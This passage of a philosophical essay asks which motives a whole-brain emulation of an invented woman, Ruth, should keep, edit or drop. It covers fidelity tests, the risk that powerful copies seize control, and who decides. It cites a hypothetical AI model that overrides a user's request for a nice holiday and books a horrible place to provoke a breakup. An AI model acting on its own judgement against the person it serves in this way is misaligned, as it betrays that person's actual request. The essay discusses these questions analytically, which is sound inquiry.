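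But the studies show no strength of opinion beyond which people are immune to these effects. Hall's participants failed to notice nearly a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale, and philosophers with settled opinions were as easily swayed as the rest. A stronger view probably gives more protection, but nobody has measured how much the strongest commitments give. No experimenter has swapped a mother's answer to whether she loves her son, for example, and it is hard to believe that she would overlook the change.

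A more serious gap is that almost all these experiments concern policies, candidates and other people's conduct. The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues explicitly excluded people's judgements about themselves. None of the studies described here tested whether wording changes which of their own desires people disown.

Research on the "true self" comes closest. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a replication, 802 participants judged whether changes in imaginary people revealed who those people really were. They were more inclined to say so for morally good changes than for bad ones, and least inclined for neutral ones. If people judge themselves in the same way, describing Ruth's temper as "standing up for herself" might make it seem more truly hers than describing it as "lashing out". But those descriptions also differ in content, and the participants were judging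 other people.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask people whether they would keep or lose one of their own desires, then ask them again a few weeks later with the desire's effects described in a different but equivalent way. A second group would need to answer the same wording twice, to show how many people change their answer anyway. The researchers could also secretly reverse some answers and see whether a smoker who hates her craving would defend it.

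### Ruth and two descriptions of one wish

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth how far she stands behind her wish for admiration, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely), and counts anything above 50 as endorsement. One version of the question says that with this wish she hands in one report in ten late, and the other says that she hands in nine in ten on time. Suppose also that people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Finally, assume that wording affects judgements about one's own desires as much as it affects moral judgements, although nobody has shown that it does.

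The corrected effect of 0.22 standard deviations is then 0.22 × 20 = 4.4 points, and the uncorrected effect of 0.50 is 10 points. If Ruth answers 47 to the version about late reports, she would answer about 51 to the other version under the corrected effect, or 57 under the uncorrected one. Either way, the researcher would record her wish as unendorsed if she saw the version about late reports and endorsed if she saw the other. If she had answered 35 to the version about late reports, she would answer about 39 or 45 to the other, and the researcher would record her wish as unendorsed whichever version she saw.

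Among 100 people whose answers to the first version formed a bell curve centered on 50, half would endorse the wish. With the second version, about 59 would endorse it if the effect is 0.22, and about 69 if it is 0.50. Neither effect would be nearly large enough to change whether Ruth endorses her love for her son, which is at about 98.

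## What a brain copy ought to have kept

Nobody can copy a human brain yet, so nobody has to decide what a copy of Ruth should keep. The most complete wiring diagrams still come from very small animals. On 3 September, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced a map of every neuron in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). People soon linked simulations based on the map to video games, but Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. The simulation that played a rhythm game could play only the one track it had trained on. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong or fast each connection is.

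The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and their wiring was mapped decades ago. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, scientists still can't reproduce the worm's brain activity in a computer, and a complete map of the mouse brain is 10 to 15 years away. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* (2026) describes mapping all their connections as far beyond what is technically and economically feasible today. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts human brain emulation in a few decades.

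AI could shorten that wait. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo written with an AI model's help, estimates that even superintelligent AI would need about six months at best, and more realistically over a year. Preparing and imaging the tissue takes time no matter how intelligent the researchers are.

The makers of a perfect copy of Ruth's brain wouldn't have to know which of her motives she endorsed, just as someone photocopying a letter doesn't have to know which sentences the writer regrets. The copy would crave cigarettes, wish it didn't, and be as unsure about church as Ruth is. The boundary between endorsed values and unendorsed drives matters if somebody wants to edit the copy, judge whether an imperfect copy has lost anything important, or decide whether to trust a copy with power.

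### Editing a copy

Ruth dislikes fishing for compliments, so someone editing a copy of her brain might offer to delete her wish for admiration. But the wish also helps her finish difficult reports. Suppose she finishes a report only if the total pull towards finishing it is at least 5. Her belief that the work is worth doing contributes 3 and her wish for admiration contributes 4, so she finishes. Without the wish, the copy has a pull of only 3, so it doesn't finish the report even though it still thinks the work is worth doing.

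The editor could instead halve the wish, which brings the total to exactly 5 and leaves no margin for a bad day. Or the editor could delete the wish and raise the pull of the work from 3 to 5. The copy would then finish its reports, but it would be devoted to the work in a way Ruth never was.

Other motives probably depend on the wish too. Ruth endorses her anger when a colleague takes credit for her work, and a copy that didn't care about recognition might not feel it. If Byrnes is right that the drive to be liked also contributes to people's disapproval of their own vanity, deleting that drive could make the copy shameless instead of modest.

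The Parkinson's patient lost her urge to gamble when she stopped taking her drug, which is better evidence that editors can remove recent additions than that they can remove old motives. Her urge was a few years old and had a known cause, whereas Ruth has wanted admiration for most of her life, and many of her values have developed around that wish.

Unlike doctors, editors of a brain copy could save a backup, try a change, and restore the backup if the change went badly. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company using this kind of trial and error on Emma, an emulation it built from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Whenever Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory of the test, adjusts her and tests her again. Eventually she holds the company's preferred values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. The company also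 gives her an aversion to reflecting on them.

Bradley and Saad tell the story to show how badly such a process could wrong a conscious being. The story also shows a weakness in any promise to remove only what a copy disowns. Emma sincerely judges her goals good, so they would count as endorsed under Watson's test. An editor could likewise leave Ruth's copy with no disowned craving by deleting either the craving or her objection to it.

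### Judging an imperfect copy

Real copies would have errors, and some errors would affect motives. The rules by which connections between neurons strengthen and weaken over hours and days are among the least understood aspects of the brain. The memo on whole brain emulation suggests that a copy with slightly wrong rules would resemble somebody after long-term drug use, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality.

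In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) thinks it is much safer to assume that a system with the right wiring could have beliefs than that it could have motivational states. A belief seems to be defined by what it does, such as supporting inferences and guiding action, whereas motivational states may also depend on the brain's chemistry. If he is right, a copy made only from the wiring diagram might know that Ruth has a son and not feel much about him.

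*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes measuring *fidelity*, the match between a copy and the original, with a large battery of tests. These would cover memory, planning, language and social understanding, as well as personal details such as particular memories. The copy should match the original's scores, so a dyslexic person should have a dyslexic copy. The proposal is sensible because psychologists have used and checked many of the tests for decades, and because the testers don't have to decide which of Ruth's traits are good.

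They do have to decide how much each trait counts. The table gives invented strengths, from 0 to 10, for Ruth's motives and for those of three imperfect copies.

| Motive | Ruth | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving for cigarettes | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Love for her son | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Wish for admiration | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Temper | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guilt about church | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

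A common way to measure a mismatch is to square each difference and add the squares. Each copy differs from Ruth by 4 points on one motive, so both have a mismatch of 16, even though Copy A has lost over half of a craving Ruth hates and Copy B has lost much of her love for her son.

One could give endorsed motives a weight of 1 and unendorsed ones a weight of 0.1. Copy A's mismatch then falls to 1.6, and Copy B's stays at 16. Copy C's mismatch depends on whether Ruth endorses her guilt. It is 1.6 under Watson's test and 16 under a test based on cares. Because the tests disagree about this one motive, the choice between them determines whether Copy C counts as nearly perfect or as badly damaged as Copy B.

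The table also wouldn't show if a copy craved cigarettes exactly as much as Ruth but no longer minded the craving. Testers would have to measure attitudes towards motives separately from the motives themselves.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no standard set of tests exists and that passing one wouldn't prove a copy faithful. They also expect that losing a biological body could change a person's needs, desires and goals. They suggest testing the copy straight after the upload to help separate copying errors from changes caused by its new life, though some of those changes might be immediate.

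Ruth's family could also judge the copy. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) asked 248 people about relatives with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or motor neurone disease. Changes in moral traits such as honesty and compassion best predicted whether a patient no longer seemed like the same person, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018) objected that somebody who says "she's not the same person" may only mean that she has changed a great deal. Even so, a great change in character is relevant to judging a copy. The 2015 study suggests that Ruth's family would notice what was wrong with Copy B, but it gives less reason to think they would notice if her guilt were missing.

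### Trusting a copy with power

Some people who write about AI safety regard a copy as the best available model of a powerful mind with acceptable values. A copy of a decent person could run much faster than the original and so become far more capable. It would still begin with her attachments, probably including some affection for the original. Ruth's copy would want to protect her son without anyone having to define "protect" for a machine. These writers don't think anyone has an equally convincing plan for giving such values to an artificial mind.

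Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, replies that having human desires, as Joseph Stalin did, is very different from caring about other people's desires. A copy would keep the original's self-interest and gain the advantages of software, such as speed and the ability to duplicate itself. Dearnaley thinks that this power could corrupt even the copy of a very moral person, and that only a well-behaved AI at least twice as smart as the smartest copies could police them.

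Supporters of copying answer that society could copy many people, choose the first few carefully, and let them restrain one another as people do now. Critics doubt that this would work, because mutual restraint has depended on nobody being far stronger than everyone else. Historical evidence favors the critics, though it includes no examples of copies. Supporters can still point out that we know much more about how people behave than about how a new kind of mind would.

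Deleting the drives the original disowned might not make a copy safe, because other people may have good reason to fear what a person endorses. JoJo, the dictator's son, endorses his own cruelty, so his copy would keep it. Deletion could also remove good drives. An editor who applied Watson's test to Huckleberry Finn would delete his sympathy for Jim.

A reader replied to Dearnaley that researchers could edit, monitor and control a copy to suit everyone else. They might have more success than with an unfamiliar artificial network, because they would have full access to a brain that neuroscientists partly understand. The reader called this dystopian and would accept it only to save humanity. The researchers would be selecting motives for safety, whether or not Ruth endorsed them.

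A trustworthy copy might also change. If it ran 100 times faster than Ruth, it would live through 12 years in about 44 days. In that many years, about one in five pairs of people swap rank on a given value, by the corrected estimate from the Dutch survey. A copy might change less than that because it was older, or more because its life was so strange.

Supporters say this needn't be bad, since people usually endorse the way their values have changed. Critics answer that the later copy would approve of its values whatever they were, like the altruist who was glad to have become an egoist.

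The University of Warwick researchers describe a different kind of copy, a *digital twin* that engineers keep updating with measurements from the living brain. Ruth's twin would stay similar to her for as long as she lived. But each update would overwrite something the twin had learned for itself, so this remedy suits a medical model better than an independent person.

### Keeping everything

Even someone who rejects editing needs a rule for what to keep, and the simplest is to keep everything. If the copy is perfect, this rule requires no boundary and no judgement of Ruth. The copy can still try to give up smoking, as she did.

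But someone has to decide whether "everything" includes the nicotine in Ruth's body, and neither choice simply leaves her as she was. Her brain has adapted to nicotine, so if engineers copied it and simulated a body without any, the copy would wake up in withdrawal. If they simulated the nicotine as well, they would be feeding an addiction she was trying to end.

The rule becomes harder to follow if someone improves the copy. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) model a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared understanding of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. They discuss how an AI should serve such a person, but the model also fits copies. They point out that if the whole system gets more computing power, some parts may benefit more than others, because some goals are harder to work out. A cleverer copy of Ruth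 would still have all her motives, but the balance between them could change, because it might become much better at winning admiration and only slightly better at understanding her son.

### Keeping what Ruth endorsed on the day of the scan

Another rule is to keep only what Ruth endorsed on the day of the scan. This treats her a little like someone making a will, in that she gets the final say and the date is clear. The rule requires determinacy and agreement on that day, but not stability over the years.

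The tests give different answers about her guilt even on a single day, and the answers also depend on the day. A scan in July would probably exclude the guilt, and one in January would include it. The wording of the question alone could change the answer about her wish for admiration.

Small uncertainties also add up. If Demaree-Cotton's estimate of 80 percent stability applied independently to each of Ruth's five motives, the chance that all five classifications would stay the same when the questions were reworded would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. For 100 motives that were each 99 percent stable, it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chances aren't equal, and her love for her son is surely more stable than the rest. But an editor would have to classify every motive in a mind, so even a low error rate could produce several errors.

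Kulveit and Hadshar describe another problem with relying on what a person says at one time. If someone asks an AI assistant to help them be more productive at work, the assistant could do so by making them stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. That fits the request, but those other concerns were also active in the person's mind when they made it. On a busy day, Ruth might sincerely disown whatever keeps distracting her from a deadline, including some of what makes her a good friend.

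### Keeping what she would endorse after reflection

Using Ruth's reflective judgement would correct for answers she gave on a busy day or to a misleading question. Emulation would also let engineers carry out that reflection instead of guessing its result. They could make a complete copy of Ruth, give it time and information, and ask what it concluded.

The engineers could run six copies, one for each order in which Ruth might consider the teacher, the meals and the calls. As before, two would disown the guilt and four would endorse it. This would be evidence of how much Ruth's conclusions depend on the order. But deciding by majority would require a reason to think the more common conclusion was the better one. The engineers would also have created six people with views of their own, and would have to decide what to do with them.

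Kulveit and Hadshar argue that asking what Ruth wants to want only moves the conflict up a level, because a person's preferences and her preferences about those preferences may fit together in many stable ways. They find it more appealing to let people deliberate for thousands of years in a protected environment, but add that an AI able to run such a process reliably would already have to be largely trustworthy.

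One could instead let the parts of a person bargain, with more computing power than they have now. Kulveit and Hadshar describe how this might go wrong. Someone asks an assistant to find a nice place for a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that they really want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke the quarrel. It has acted on a conclusion the person might have reached after years of thought, instead of on their request for a nice holiday.

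They also discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch about agreements between parties with different beliefs. If no change to an agreement could make one party better off by its own lights without making another worse off, the agreement must increasingly favour whichever party predicts events better. Suppose two parts of Ruth start with equal weight. The part that wants admiration gave 80 percent probability to each of ten events that happened, and the part that feels guilty gave each of them 60 percent. The first part's weight relative to the second is then

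(0.8 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 18.

The part of Ruth that wants admiration wins because it pays close attention to other people's reactions, not because she endorses it. Kulveit and Hadshar call this outcome "somewhat cruel".

### Who would do the sorting

Experiments suggest that the values of whoever applied these rules would influence the results. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) asked people whether a change in someone's behaviour, such as a neglectful father becoming a devoted one, came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" shaped by society, or from neither. Participants credited the true self more often when the change was for the better.

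This might be a reasonable guess, since most people want to be good. A second study made that explanation less likely. It used changes that liberals and conservatives evaluate differently, and participants tended to see the true self in the changes that matched their own values.

The third study concerned a man called Mark. In one version, he is a Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong but feels attracted to men. In the other, he believes homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Liberals tended to place his true self on the side that accepted homosexuality, whether that was his beliefs or his feelings, and conservatives were less inclined to. Participants overall didn't consistently place it in either his beliefs or his feelings.

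The replication described earlier supports the general finding that people favour good changes. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) also found this tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of humanity, so it doesn't seem to be peculiar to optimistic Americans.

Judging a stranger from a few sentences is still very different from examining Ruth's whole brain. With so little information, people may fall back on their own values. The participants also answered questions about the "true self", which may mean something different from what a person endorses, and none of them had to decide what to delete. The experiments are good evidence of a bias in quick judgements, but they only suggest that careful judgements might be biased too.

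Adding more judges wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose each churchgoer has a 70 percent chance of classing Ruth's guilt as endorsed, each non-churchgoer has a 30 percent chance, and the judges vote independently. A panel of five churchgoers, deciding by majority, would class it as endorsed about 84 percent of the time, and a panel of five non-churchgoers about 16 percent. Voting reduces random errors, but it strengthens a leaning that the judges share. A mixed panel would be fairer, though its decision would depend on the mix.

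Ruth's own judgement may not be neutral either. Yiyue Zhang and Mark Alicke (2021) found that people think more highly of their own true selves than of other people's, so she might keep the motives that flatter her. But she would at least be judging by her own standards rather than a panel's.

### Letting the copy decide

That is an argument for keeping everything at first and letting the copy decide what to change. This rule relies less on a well-defined boundary than the other forms of editing do, because the copy can leave most of its motives unsorted. It also resembles what Ruth already does when she tries to give up smoking.

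What the copy keeps may depend on which trait it deletes first. Ruth's temper embarrasses her partly because she wants people to admire her. If the copy deletes its wish for admiration first, it may stop minding its temper and keep it. If it deletes the temper first, it may go on to delete the wish and lose both. It could endorse every step in either case.

The copy could also get rid of dissatisfaction directly. Linssen and Koene mention "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's reward centre. They expect some people to consider it unethical and others to defend it as a right. A copy that made itself blissfully content would have no inclination to change anything, so whatever motives it had left might pass Frankfurt's 1992 test for endorsement.

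A copy's freedom to edit itself also does nothing to protect other people. A tyrant's copy, for example, could delete any scruples it had left. If a copy has power over other people, they have a claim to some say in which changes it may make, even though their judgement of its true self may be biased.

A copy with little power would benefit from keeping a backup, making one change at a time, and waiting until it had approved each change in several different moods. It would probably delete the craving, which Ruth wants to be rid of all year round, and keep the guilt, because it would refuse to delete that in January. But keeping the guilt depends on the copy having winters, and the people who run its virtual surroundings might decide whether it does.
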